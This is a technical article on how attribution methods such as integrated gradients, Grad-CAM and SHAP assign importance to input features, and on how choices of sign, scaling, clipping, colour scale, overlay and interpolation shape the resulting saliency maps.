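# Visualising attributions for images, text and hidden layers

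## What an attribution figure shows and where errors can enter

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For example, it assigns a number to every pixel in a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", or to every word in a film review that a language model rates as hostile. The same methods can assign numbers to units inside the model. Developers use attributions to look for faults in models and training data, and medical researchers have tried using them to help doctors grade retinal photographs.

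A photograph can have a million pixels, so readers see a figure made from the attributions rather than the numbers themselves. The figure is often a saliency map, an image that shows each attribution at the position of its pixel or region. Such a figure can mislead because the attributions misrepresent the model or because the drawing misrepresents the attributions. Writers on the subject use "faithful" for the absence of either fault, so the word is ambiguous unless they specify whether they mean faithful to the model or to the attributions.

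### Basic terms

A model here is a function that turns an input into one or more numbers, its outputs. An image classifier has one output for each class. The raw output for a class is its score, or logit, which can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

An input feature is any part of the input that receives a number. For images, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists candidates ranging from single pixels and square patches to superpixels (groups of pixels with similar colour) and whole objects. For text, the feature is usually a token, a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

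A neural network processes its input through a series of hidden layers before producing an output. Each unit in a hidden layer is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small detector at every position of the image. That detector is called a channel, and its activations across all positions form a grid called a feature map. A neuron in such a network is one channel at one position.

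An attribution always concerns a chosen output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the attribution for output $c$ as a list $R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N]$, with one number for each of the $N$ input features. The whole list may change if a different output is chosen.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input against which they measure contributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using one by arguing that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The paper uses a black picture as the baseline for images. For text, it replaces each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, with zeros.

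Given a baseline $x'$, a method has the property of completeness if its attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness is also called summation to delta or, in game theory, efficiency. It matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium estimated from a customer's credit record. But completeness constrains only the total of the attributions, so a method that assigned the entire difference to the first pixel of every image would also satisfy it.

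### How the common methods produce their numbers

**Gradient.** The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the class score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built their saliency maps this way in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method. The sign of a raw gradient shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign and kept only the largest magnitude among each pixel's red, green and blue gradients.

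Gradients can also miss a contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each input feature by its gradient, just as analysts of linear models multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. The result can be positive or negative. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference from the plain gradient with a model of future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which help someone decide where to invest more money. If someone has already put 100 into the first investment and 1 into the second, the products are 105 and 10, so the first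 accounts for most of the capital. On the flat function above, the product is zero because the gradient is zero.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed this method to cure that failure. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

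For the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, as it should be. Attributions can be positive or negative, and they satisfy completeness. A computer replaces the integral with a sum, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. It advises developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

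**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of on pixels. They take the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and average it over all positions to get one weight $\alpha^c_k$ per channel. They then add up the weighted maps and pass the sum through a ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

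Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for two of the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The ReLU sets negative values to zero to keep only regions that favour the class, so the map cannot show evidence against it. The map's values also have no fixed total.

**Shapley-based methods.** The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features under the name SHAP. Start with no feature known, when the expected output is simply the model's average output, the "base value". Reveal the features one at a time and record how far the expected output moves at each step. Since the steps depend on the order, a feature's SHAP value is its average step over all orders:

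$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The values can be positive or negative, and they sum to the output minus the base value. Their drawback is the amount of computation they need. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all, so users sample a few orders or work with superpixels.

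Two respectable attribution methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight path from the baseline, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole output of 1. Under the Shapley rule, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the second input is changed from its baseline, whichever input that is, so averaging over both orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients, but they concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

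### An example by hand

The model $f = 3a - 2b$ has gradients of 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives attributions of +3 and −2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for both features gives the same values, because the gradient is constant along the path. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, so it also gives these values if $a$ and $b$ average zero in the data. The attributions sum to 1, which is the difference between the model's output at this input (1) and at the baseline (0).

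If the figure shows only magnitudes, it shows 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, as two bars or as one bright pixel beside a slightly dimmer one. Feature $b$ lowered the output, which would have been 3 with $b$ at zero, but a reader will take $b$ for the second-best reason for the output. The magnitudes also sum to 5, which corresponds to nothing in the model. Deleting the negative value, as Grad-CAM's ReLU would, removes $b$ from the figure, so the reader cannot tell a feature that lowered the output from one that had no effect.

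For this reason, Ancona and colleagues left magnitude-only saliency maps out of their comparison of methods. Dropping the sign can also hide differences between models. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) give this as one reason attributions from trained and randomly initialised networks looked alike in an earlier test.

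The methods agree on this example because the model is linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider any method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to features that never affect the output, and assigns a weighted sum of models the same weighted sum of their attributions. They prove that on a linear model such a method must return the gradient times the distance from the baseline. On a smooth curved model a remainder appears, and their bound on it grows with the curvature and the number of features. For an image with a million pixels, the theorem therefore allows considerable disagreement between methods unless the model is close to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also note that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation would be, and Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that any of the proposed axioms is absolutely necessary.

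### From model to reader

Four steps lead from a model's prediction to a reader's conclusion. The model computes an output, the attribution method turns that computation into numbers, the display turns the numbers into a picture, and the reader interprets the picture and perhaps acts on it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe these steps in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* and give three reasons why a person may find an explanation hard to understand.

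The model may use an input differently from how a person would. A reader who expects $b$ to support the output in the example above will find its attribution of −2 strange, but it is correct. In a real case from the 2019 paper, the attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease highlighted a notch in a retinal photograph, although the notch is not a sign of the disease. The authors suspect that some makes of camera supplied a large share of certain cases, so the notch became a useful clue in training. The odd-looking map may well have been valuable because it exposed this clue.

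The attribution method may misrepresent the model, and drawing the figure more carefully cannot correct this. For example, the plain gradient assigns zero attribution to the only feature of the flat function.

The display may distort the numbers by dropping their signs or by using a colour scale stretched to fit the largest values. A few pixels have very large attributions, so such a scale leaves most of the others too dark to see.

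An error in the model, the attribution method or the display can produce a picture that makes no sense to the reader. Even specialists find it hard to tell model errors from method errors. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the two, or to separate either one from the side effects of feeding the model altered images, so they turned to axioms. Display errors are easier to check, since the maker of a figure has the numbers and can compare them with what is visible.

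### Decisions that come before any drawing

An attribution depends on which of a classifier's outputs it explains, such as a logit, a probability or the difference between two logits, and the choice can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose the cat logit is $3a - 2b$ and the dog logit is $3a - 4b$, with $a = b = 1$ and a zero baseline. For the cat logit, $b$ gets −2. For cat minus dog, which is $2b$, $a$ gets zero and $b$ gets +2, because $b$ lowers the dog logit more than the cat logit. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "cat" depends on the same difference, so its whole rise from 0.50 at the baseline to about 0.88 is attributed to $b$.

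Papers differ on whether to explain a class's logit or its probability. Selvaraju and colleagues explain the logit. For a photograph of a fireboat, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues explain the probability because, they argue, it captures why the model chose this label over the others. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when generating images typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A figure meant to show the evidence for a cat should use the cat logit, and one meant to show why the model chose cat over dog should use the difference between the two logits.

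Attributions depend on the baseline. In the first example, changing only the baseline for $b$ from 0 to 1 makes the attributions +3 and 0, which sum to 3 because the output at the new baseline is −2. Feature $b$ gets 0 because its value now equals its baseline. The same thing happens to images with a black baseline. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that integrated gradients then gives the black pixels of a black camera exactly zero attribution, although those pixels very likely helped the model recognise the camera.

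Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions measured from that picture could contain traces of the alteration. For object recognition, a black image or an image of pure noise contains no signal, though black may give cleaner edges.

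What an attribution map should show depends on who will use it and why. A developer looking for faults needs to see the notch in the retinal photograph, even if it looks irrelevant. A doctor uses the map to reach a diagnosis, so its success is measured by how accurate the doctor and model are together. A display tuned to highlight what doctors already consider important would please them but hide the cases where the model relies on something else. To help both readers interpret the map, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues ask for a label with the class name and prediction score, and a note on whether the colours distinguish positive from negative attributions. The label should also state the baseline, because without it readers can't tell whether a zero means that a feature did not matter or that it happened to match the baseline.

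## Turning pixel attributions into colours

A classifier receives a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and methods such as integrated gradients return an attribution for each number. A saliency map shows one colour per pixel. Turning the attributions into a map takes five steps: combine the colour channels, keep or drop the sign, set the range of values that the colours cover, clip extreme values, and choose a colour scale. (A colour channel is the red, green or blue part of the image, not a channel inside a convolutional network.) Grad-CAM gives one non-negative number per position, so it doesn't need the first two steps. Plotting libraries have defaults for most of these steps, so someone can publish a map without thinking about any of them.

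### Combining the colour channels

Suppose a pixel has attributions of +0.5 for red, −0.4 for green and +0.1 for blue. Their sum is 0.2, the sum of their magnitudes is 1.0, and their largest magnitude is 0.5. For a second pixel with attributions of +0.2, +0.1 and 0, the same three values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The second pixel is brighter if brightness represents the sum of the attributions, but the first is more than three times as bright if it represents the sum of their magnitudes.

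Adding the three channels suits methods that satisfy completeness, because the pixel values still sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. *Expresso-AI* (Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues, 2023) adds them for this reason in its maps for a network that estimates the severity of depression from videos of faces. Averaging produces the same picture, since it divides every pixel by three. With both methods, positive and negative values can cancel, so a pixel with +0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue gets a value of 0 even though its colour affected the output.

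Magnitudes make more sense for plain gradients, which have no total to preserve. The sum of a pixel's three gradients is the rate at which the score changes when all three channels brighten together. The sum of their magnitudes is the fastest rate if each channel can move up or down by the same small amount, and the largest magnitude is the fastest rate from changing one channel alone. If the score rises with red and falls with green, the gradients may cancel in the plain sum, so a map of sensitivity should use one of the two measures based on magnitudes. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest magnitude.

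In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) compared four rules on photographs of barley grains, using classifiers that detect a fungal infection and missing husk. The rules were the mean, the maximum, the maximum magnitude and the root mean square, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i R_i^2}$, which is 0.37 for the first pixel above. They warn that the last two return only positive values and so change the meaning of a signed explanation. The plain maximum can be worse, because it can turn strong evidence against the class into weak evidence for it. For a pixel with −0.9, −0.5 and +0.1, it returns +0.1.

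### Keeping or dropping the sign

A heatmap that shows only magnitudes can drop the sign before or after combining the channels, and the results differ. Captum, an attribution library from Meta, adds the channels and then takes the magnitude, which gives 0.2 for the first pixel. The procedure introduced with SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, takes magnitudes first and gives 1.0. The caption "absolute attribution" would be accurate for either result.

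One reason to drop the sign is to compare methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks attribution methods on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Class activation maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, have no negative values, so the benchmark takes the absolute value of every map and rescales it to between 0 and 1 before scoring. This puts all the methods on one scale, but for methods that produce signed values, it also ranks the strongest evidence against a class among the most important pixels for that class.

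Another reason to drop the sign applies to plain gradients, where the sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Suppose a classifier recognises balls by their contrast with the background. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score, and brightening a black ball on a white background may lower it, although both balls are evidence for the class. With integrated gradients or gradient times input, a negative value means that the pixel lowered the output relative to the baseline, so dropping the sign discards that information.

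Signed maps can be cluttered, however. In their 2019 study of displays, Sundararajan and colleagues observed two patterns of negative attribution. Often negative pixels lie beside positive ones within the same object, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. These negatives mostly add visual noise. Less often, a whole object is negative because it is evidence against the predicted class, and readers need to see this. Since nobody can know in advance which pattern a model will produce, Sundararajan and colleagues advise showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negatives only if they prove mostly redundant.

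### Setting the range

The attributions now have to fit a screen's brightness range of 0 to 255. Sundararajan and colleagues start from graphical integrity, the statistician Edward Tufte's principle that a display should keep the proportions of its data, so a feature with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright. A display can only approximate this because perceived brightness does not grow in proportion to the light from the screen. The nearest simple rule is linear scaling, which maps the largest magnitude to 255 and zero to 0.

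Many programs use min-max scaling instead, which maps the smallest value to one end of the colour scale and the largest to the other. This is misleading when the values can be positive or negative. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, another attribution library, demonstrates the problem with values from −0.5 to 1.0 and a colour scale that goes from blue through white to red. Min-max scaling puts white at the midpoint, 0.25, so pixels with zero or weak positive attribution appear pale blue and the whole map seems mostly negative. A symmetric range, here −1.0 to 1.0, fixes this by putting white at zero and making equal magnitudes equally strong in red and blue.

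Scaling positive and negative attributions separately causes a different distortion. If the strongest positive attribution is 0.9 and the strongest negative is −0.1, both are shown at full colour strength, and a reader will think the evidence for and against the class is balanced. Sundararajan and colleagues nonetheless assume separate scaling in their worked examples. Scaling both signs by the same factor avoids the problem.

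The colour scale for an unsigned attribution map needs a fixed lower end. If magnitudes run from 0.6 to 0.8, min-max scaling gives pixels at 0.6 the colour that readers take to mean "no importance". Zennit's documentation recommends setting the lower end to zero for unsigned data.

### Clipping and coverage

A linear scale preserves proportions but may leave most of the attribution invisible. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a photograph of a fireboat that a GoogLeNet network labelled correctly. They computed integrated gradients from a black baseline, kept the positive values and gave the strongest pixel full brightness. The water jets on the left lit up, while the jets on the right and the boat stayed dark. The map looked much like one that showed only the 500 strongest pixels, which account for just 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude.

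Attributions have a long tail, with a few very large values and many weak ones that together hold most of the total. Across 63 images, Sundararajan and colleagues found that it takes about 150,000 pixels out of a million to reach 80% of the total magnitude. The pattern held for integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. They therefore added their own requirement, coverage, which is that a large fraction of the important features should be visible. A designer can measure coverage by choosing the faintest colour that readers can distinguish from the background, adding up the magnitudes of all pixels at least that strong, and dividing by the total.

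Clipping improves coverage by setting every value above a threshold to the threshold itself. In the fireboat map, a group of the strongest pixels holds 75% of the positive attribution, and the weakest pixel in that group is 25 times weaker than the maximum. On a linear scale, that pixel gets a brightness of 255/25, or about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces the ratio between the maximum and this pixel from 25 to 5. Its brightness rises to 255/5, or 51, which makes it and all stronger pixels visible.

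After clipping, however, readers can no longer compare the strongest pixels. Since the ratio fell by a factor of five, the threshold must be a fifth of the original maximum, so a pixel at the maximum now looks the same as one five times weaker. In an image of a million pixels, 10,000 are shown at full brightness. Readers can see from the clipped map that both groups of water jets mattered, but may be unable to tell which mattered more.

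A square-root scale is another way to compress the range. It would also lift the pixel at 1/25 of the maximum to 1/5 of full brightness, and it would keep the strongest pixels in order. But it distorts proportions throughout the map, since a pixel with twice the attribution of another would be only 1.4 times as bright. Clipping at the 99th percentile preserves the proportions among the other 99% of pixels.

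Some makers clip at the bottom as well. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, set everything below the 80th percentile to a lower bound and everything above the 99th to an upper bound. With lower threshold $p_0$ and upper threshold $p_1$, an attribution $u$ becomes

$$N(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{u - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & p_0 < u < p_1 \\ 1 & u \ge p_1. \end{cases}$$

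A positive lower threshold also distorts the proportions among the visible pixels. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, attributions of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.25 and 0.75, so a pixel with twice the attribution looks three times as bright. The lower threshold also leaves four in five pixels blank. Li and colleagues judge maps partly by whether they focus on the object and have a clear shape, and blanking the weak pixels helps almost any map meet these criteria. A tidy map is therefore evidence for an attribution method only when compared with maps from other methods that use the same clipping.

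The choice of clipping thresholds can change whether a reader judges a map to be faithful. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew Grad-CAM maps in several styles and asked 90 people which versions faithfully captured an object in the photograph. The 30 people assigned to heatmaps saw each map with nine pairs of clipping thresholds. For a photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted only six of the nine heatmaps, although all nine showed the same attributions.

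Clipping can also bring out features that a doctor needs. Sundararajan and colleagues show a retinal photograph for which many small haemorrhages did not show up in the unclipped map. Clipping at the 30th and 95th percentiles made them visible, but ophthalmologists who compared many pairs of clipped and unclipped maps mostly preferred the unclipped ones.

A clipping percentage is ambiguous on its own because it can mean a share of the pixels or a share of the total attribution. *SmoothGrad* (2017) caps values at the 99th percentile of pixels and reports that maps may come out almost entirely black without this step. Captum clips the strongest pixels that together hold 2% of the total attribution, which is usually a much smaller group. In the fireboat map, 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the attribution, so the top 2% takes at most 130 pixels, whereas a 99th-percentile cap affects 10,000 pixels in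 a million-pixel image. Captum's "2%" therefore clips far fewer pixels than SmoothGrad's "1%" and leaves more of the weaker pixels too faint to see.

An outlier can also make a map too bright. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that, without clipping, an outlier can make everything in a normalised map seem about equally important. Under min-max scaling, this happens when the outlier is negative. If one pixel has an attribution of −10 and the rest lie between 0 and 1, the rest all end up in the top tenth of the colour scale.

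### One scale per image or one for the whole set

Figures often show maps for several images side by side. Suppose the strongest pixel has an attribution of 0.8 in one image and 0.02 in another. If the software scales each map by its own maximum, both pixels get a brightness of 255 and look equally important. On a shared scale with 0.8 at the top, the second pixel gets a brightness of about 6 (0.02/0.8 × 255), and its map looks black.

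Tětková and colleagues describe this problem for their images of barley grains. They argue that magnitudes from the same attribution method should be comparable across images, and that scaling each image separately hides the differences. They therefore normalise a whole set of explanations by the 99th percentile of their values, rather than the maximum, so that one extreme pixel cannot darken every map. They use a separate scale for each method because different methods produce values of very different sizes.

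Scaling each map separately can create a pattern where there is nothing to show, because the strongest value gets full brightness even if it is noise. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) draws maps of where a network detects a concept chosen by the user. In one experiment, the concept was an artificial tag added to photographs, and the test set had 200 images with the tag and 200 without. When the tag was present, scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum could work about as well as using limits fixed for the concept, but it substantially raised the values on images without the tag. Captum's code partly guards against this problem by printing a warning that the picture may be misleading if the value it is about to divide by is close to zero.

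Separate scaling is still useful for seeing detail within a faint map. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) distinguishes the uses of separate and shared scales for heatmaps that mark unusual regions in an image and split into several components. Giving each component its own scale brings out its nuances across images, while a shared scale lets viewers compare components and add them up by eye. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the formula with two thresholds to a whole set of attribution maps, taking both percentiles from all the values in the set, so a region appears only if it is strong relative to the set. A figure needs a shared scale if its caption compares images. Separate scales are enough for showing where the evidence lies within one image, provided the maker prints the value at the top of each scale.

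On a shared scale, a map can look faint even when the total attribution is large, because the attribution may be spread over many pixels. Fifty pixels at 0.02 add up to 1.0, more than a single pixel at 0.8. Printing the total beside each map prevents readers from mistaking a faint map for a lack of evidence.

The frames of a video can likewise share one colour scale or each have their own. Moreno and colleagues use one scale for all 16 frames of a clip, and let the top 2% of the attribution fall outside the range. When a frame brightens, its attributions are therefore larger, which would not necessarily be true if each frame had its own scale. They report that this produced very smooth maps, unlike the speckled maps common for single images. However, they give no measurements of smoothness and do not compare the result with frame-by-frame scaling on the same clips, so the smoothness may come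 partly from the network, which processes neighbouring frames together.

The same video maps highlight headsets and microphones, and Moreno and colleagues suspect that participants who wore them had more depressive labels in the training data. But the maps drop the sign and display only magnitudes, so a viewer cannot see whether a headset raised or lowered the predicted severity. A signed map would have shown whether the attributions agree with that explanation.

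### Choosing the colour scale

A sequential scale runs in one direction, for example from white to dark blue, and suits values that range upward from zero. A diverging scale has a neutral colour in the middle and a different colour on each side, which suits signed attributions if the neutral colour sits exactly at zero. A rainbow scale passes through many hues. The best known, jet, runs from blue through green and yellow to red.

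According to *FM-G-CAM* (2023), class activation maps usually appear in jet or in viridis, a sequential scale that runs from dark purple to yellow. The paper prefers viridis, offering the opinion that jet's many colours can confuse readers. Experimental support comes from Liu and Heer, who found rainbow scales the worst for putting colours in order and wanted to abandon them, as reported in *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021). The review also covers Reda and colleagues, who would keep rainbow and other many-hued scales for reading values from maps where the data change over short distances.

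This exception offers little support for using jet in saliency maps. Readers of a saliency map mainly need to see which regions have higher values than others, and rainbow colormaps show that order badly. Reda and colleagues recommend many hues for finely detailed maps, but Grad-CAM maps vary smoothly because software enlarges them from a coarse grid. Pixel-level gradient maps do have fine detail, but few people try to read the value of a single pixel from them.

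Colour scales can also bias estimates of an average, which readers make informally when judging how much a whole object mattered. In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles of DMRI* (2018), participants estimated the average value of coloured tubes drawn from diffusion MRI scans, which trace nerve fibres. The scale had no significant overall effect on the size of their errors. But with a rainbow of constant lightness more participants overestimated the average, and with a diverging scale more underestimated it. A grey scale, a scale running through the colours of a heated object, and a softer blue-to-red scale called coolwarm had the least bias in either direction. The tubes differ enough from photographs that the direction of the bias may not carry over.

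There is little direct evidence about colour scales for attribution heatmaps. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, showed 455 people heatmaps in three colour scales and asked whether the model's prediction was correct. Two scales, coolwarm and a plain blue-white-red, were diverging. The third, cividis, is sequential and designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. The paper concludes that the colour scale made no difference to accuracy, but its published tests compare participants with and without visual impairments under each scale, not one scale with another. Accuracy was also so close to chance that it was unlikely to reveal a difference between the scales.

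The study found that the 78 participants with self-reported visual impairments, most of them colour-blind, felt less confident and found the task harder than the other participants. Cividis did not close this gap. The difference between the two groups' efficiency ratings had an effect size of 0.25 with blue-white-red, 0.52 with cividis and 0.69 with coolwarm, where zero means no difference. Anyone making a figure should therefore test it on colour-blind readers, even if its colour scale was designed for them.

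The meaning of a colour also varies between tools. In Captum's signed maps, and in those of Tětková and colleagues, green marks positive attributions and red marks negative ones. In Zennit's default scale, red is positive and blue is negative. A reader who switches between these scales without a colour bar (the strip beside a map that matches colours to values) will read evidence for the class as evidence against it. People with the most common form of colour blindness confuse red and green, so blue and red are the safer choice for the two signs.

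### How the baseline shows through

Some dark areas in a map come from the attribution method, and no choice of colours will bring them out. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, $x_i - x'_i$, so a black baseline gave the black camera's pixels zero attribution. With a white baseline the camera can receive attribution, but any white background gets zero.

The multiplication also affects pixels that are dark but not black. If two pixels have the same average gradient of 2 and values of 0.1 and 0.9, a black baseline gives them attributions of 0.2 and 1.8. The map therefore reproduces some of the photograph's light and shade. *SmoothGrad* observes that multiplying by the input tends to produce simpler and sharper maps, but that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image.

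*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against multiplying gradients by the input, saying that this artificially enhances the picture and helps only with images. *SmoothGrad* is more favourable, since the product makes sense when the aim is to show each pixel's contribution to the total score. Without the multiplication, integrated gradients would lose completeness and measure average sensitivity instead. Drawing a map with and without the multiplication, as *SmoothGrad* does, or with both a black and a white baseline, shows how much the image itself shapes the map. If an object appears in only one of the maps, its absence from the other does not show that the model ignored it.

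A baseline of zeros can be grey rather than black, because many networks receive pixels from which software has subtracted the average colour of the training images. Zero then stands for that average, usually a dull grey, so grey pixels vanish from the map.

### What the libraries do by default

Captum's plotting function, in a copy of the code from June 2026, sums the attributions across colour channels and by default takes the magnitude of the result. It then clips the top 2% of the total attribution, scales each image separately and draws the map in shades of blue without a colour bar. Seldon's documentation for its library Alibi Explain describes a function of the same name with the same defaults for sign, clipping and colour bar. Zennit keeps the sign but uses min-max scaling with its blue-white-red colours, despite a warning against this combination in its own documentation. signxai,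 a smaller library, clips at the 99th percentile of magnitudes and centres a diverging colour scale on zero.

| Library | Sign | Clipping | Range and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Dropped | Top 2% of total attribution | Zero to the clipping threshold, white to blue |
| Zennit | Kept | None | Minimum to maximum, blue-white-red |
| signxai | Kept | Top 1% of pixels by magnitude | Symmetric about zero, blue-white-red |

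For signed attributions, Captum users should set the sign option to "all", which gives a symmetric red-white-green scale, and turn on the colour bar. Zennit users need to switch on the symmetric range. Zennit also accepts fixed upper and lower limits, so every image in a figure can have the same scale. Captum's function has no such setting, but it treats the array it receives as one image, so users can give several maps a shared scale by joining them into one array before plotting.

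## Placing the map over the image: overlays, regions and outlines

Readers of a saliency map need to match each colour to a part of the photograph. Overlaying the map makes this easy but hides what lies under the colours. If the two are side by side, the photograph stays clear, but readers have to match positions by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues borrow Tufte's term "layer separation" for the goal of keeping both visible. They are thinking of experts such as doctors, who often want to look at the image itself, either to check what the map highlights or to form a fresh opinion.

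### Ways to combine the map and the image

| Display | What readers see of the image | What they see of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Everything | Everything, but away from the image |
| Transparent overlay | A tinted version | Everything, in altered colours |
| Map over a greyscale image | Shapes and shading, but no colour | Everything except what is too faint to see |
| Mask | Only the parts above a threshold | Whether each pixel passes the threshold |
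| Contours | Nearly everything | A few levels, as curves of equal attribution |
| Outlines | Nearly everything | The borders of selected regions |

A transparent overlay mixes two colours at every pixel. With opacity $\alpha$,

$$\text{displayed colour} = \alpha \times \text{map colour} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{image colour}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the map colours two pixels pure red, (255, 0, 0), because they have the same high attribution. Over white snow the result is pink, (255, 128, 128), and over black fur it is dark red, (128, 0, 0). Neither colour appears on the colour bar, and readers may think the attributions differ. An overlay can also tint areas with no attribution. The jet scale, for example, puts blue over every pixel with a value of zero. Tying opacity to the size of the attribution avoids this tint, because pixels with zero attribution then look the same as in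 the photograph.

Sundararajan and colleagues lay their maps over a greyscale copy of the photograph, so that any colour in the figure comes from the attributions. This removes the photograph's own colour, which an expert may need. They suggest letting readers of an interactive figure click to switch between the map and the original. A printed figure can show the original beside the overlay.

### How a coarse grid becomes a smooth blob

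Grad-CAM computes its values on the grid of a late convolutional layer. In the widely used ResNet image classifiers, the last such grid is 7 by 7 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. The finished map has 50,176 values, of which Grad-CAM computes 49. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies the other 99.9%.

The usual choice is bilinear interpolation, which puts each grid value at the centre of its square and fills the pixels in between with weighted averages of the four nearest values. Take a grid with a 1 in one cell and zeros everywhere else. At a pixel $d_x$ to the side of that cell's centre and $d_y$ above or below it, the map shows

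$$\left(1 - \frac{|d_x|}{32}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|d_y|}{32}\right)$$

as long as both distances are under 32 pixels. The value falls to 0.5 at the middle of the cell's edge, 16 pixels from the centre, and to 0.25 at its corner. It reaches zero 32 pixels out, so the spot is 64 pixels wide and spills into all eight neighbouring cells, although Grad-CAM gave each of them a zero. Inside the cell, the map brightens towards the centre, although Grad-CAM computed a single number for the whole square. If a bird's eye happens to lie at the centre, a reader may conclude that the model looked at the eye. Drawing the grid as 49 flat squares looks cruder but shows its real resolution.

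Even flat squares give only a rough idea of location, because a value in a late layer depends on a much larger part of the image than its own square. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore argues that bilinear interpolation fails to connect what a grid cell means with what a pixel means. Its alternative computes each pixel's value from the whole grid, using bell-shaped weights.

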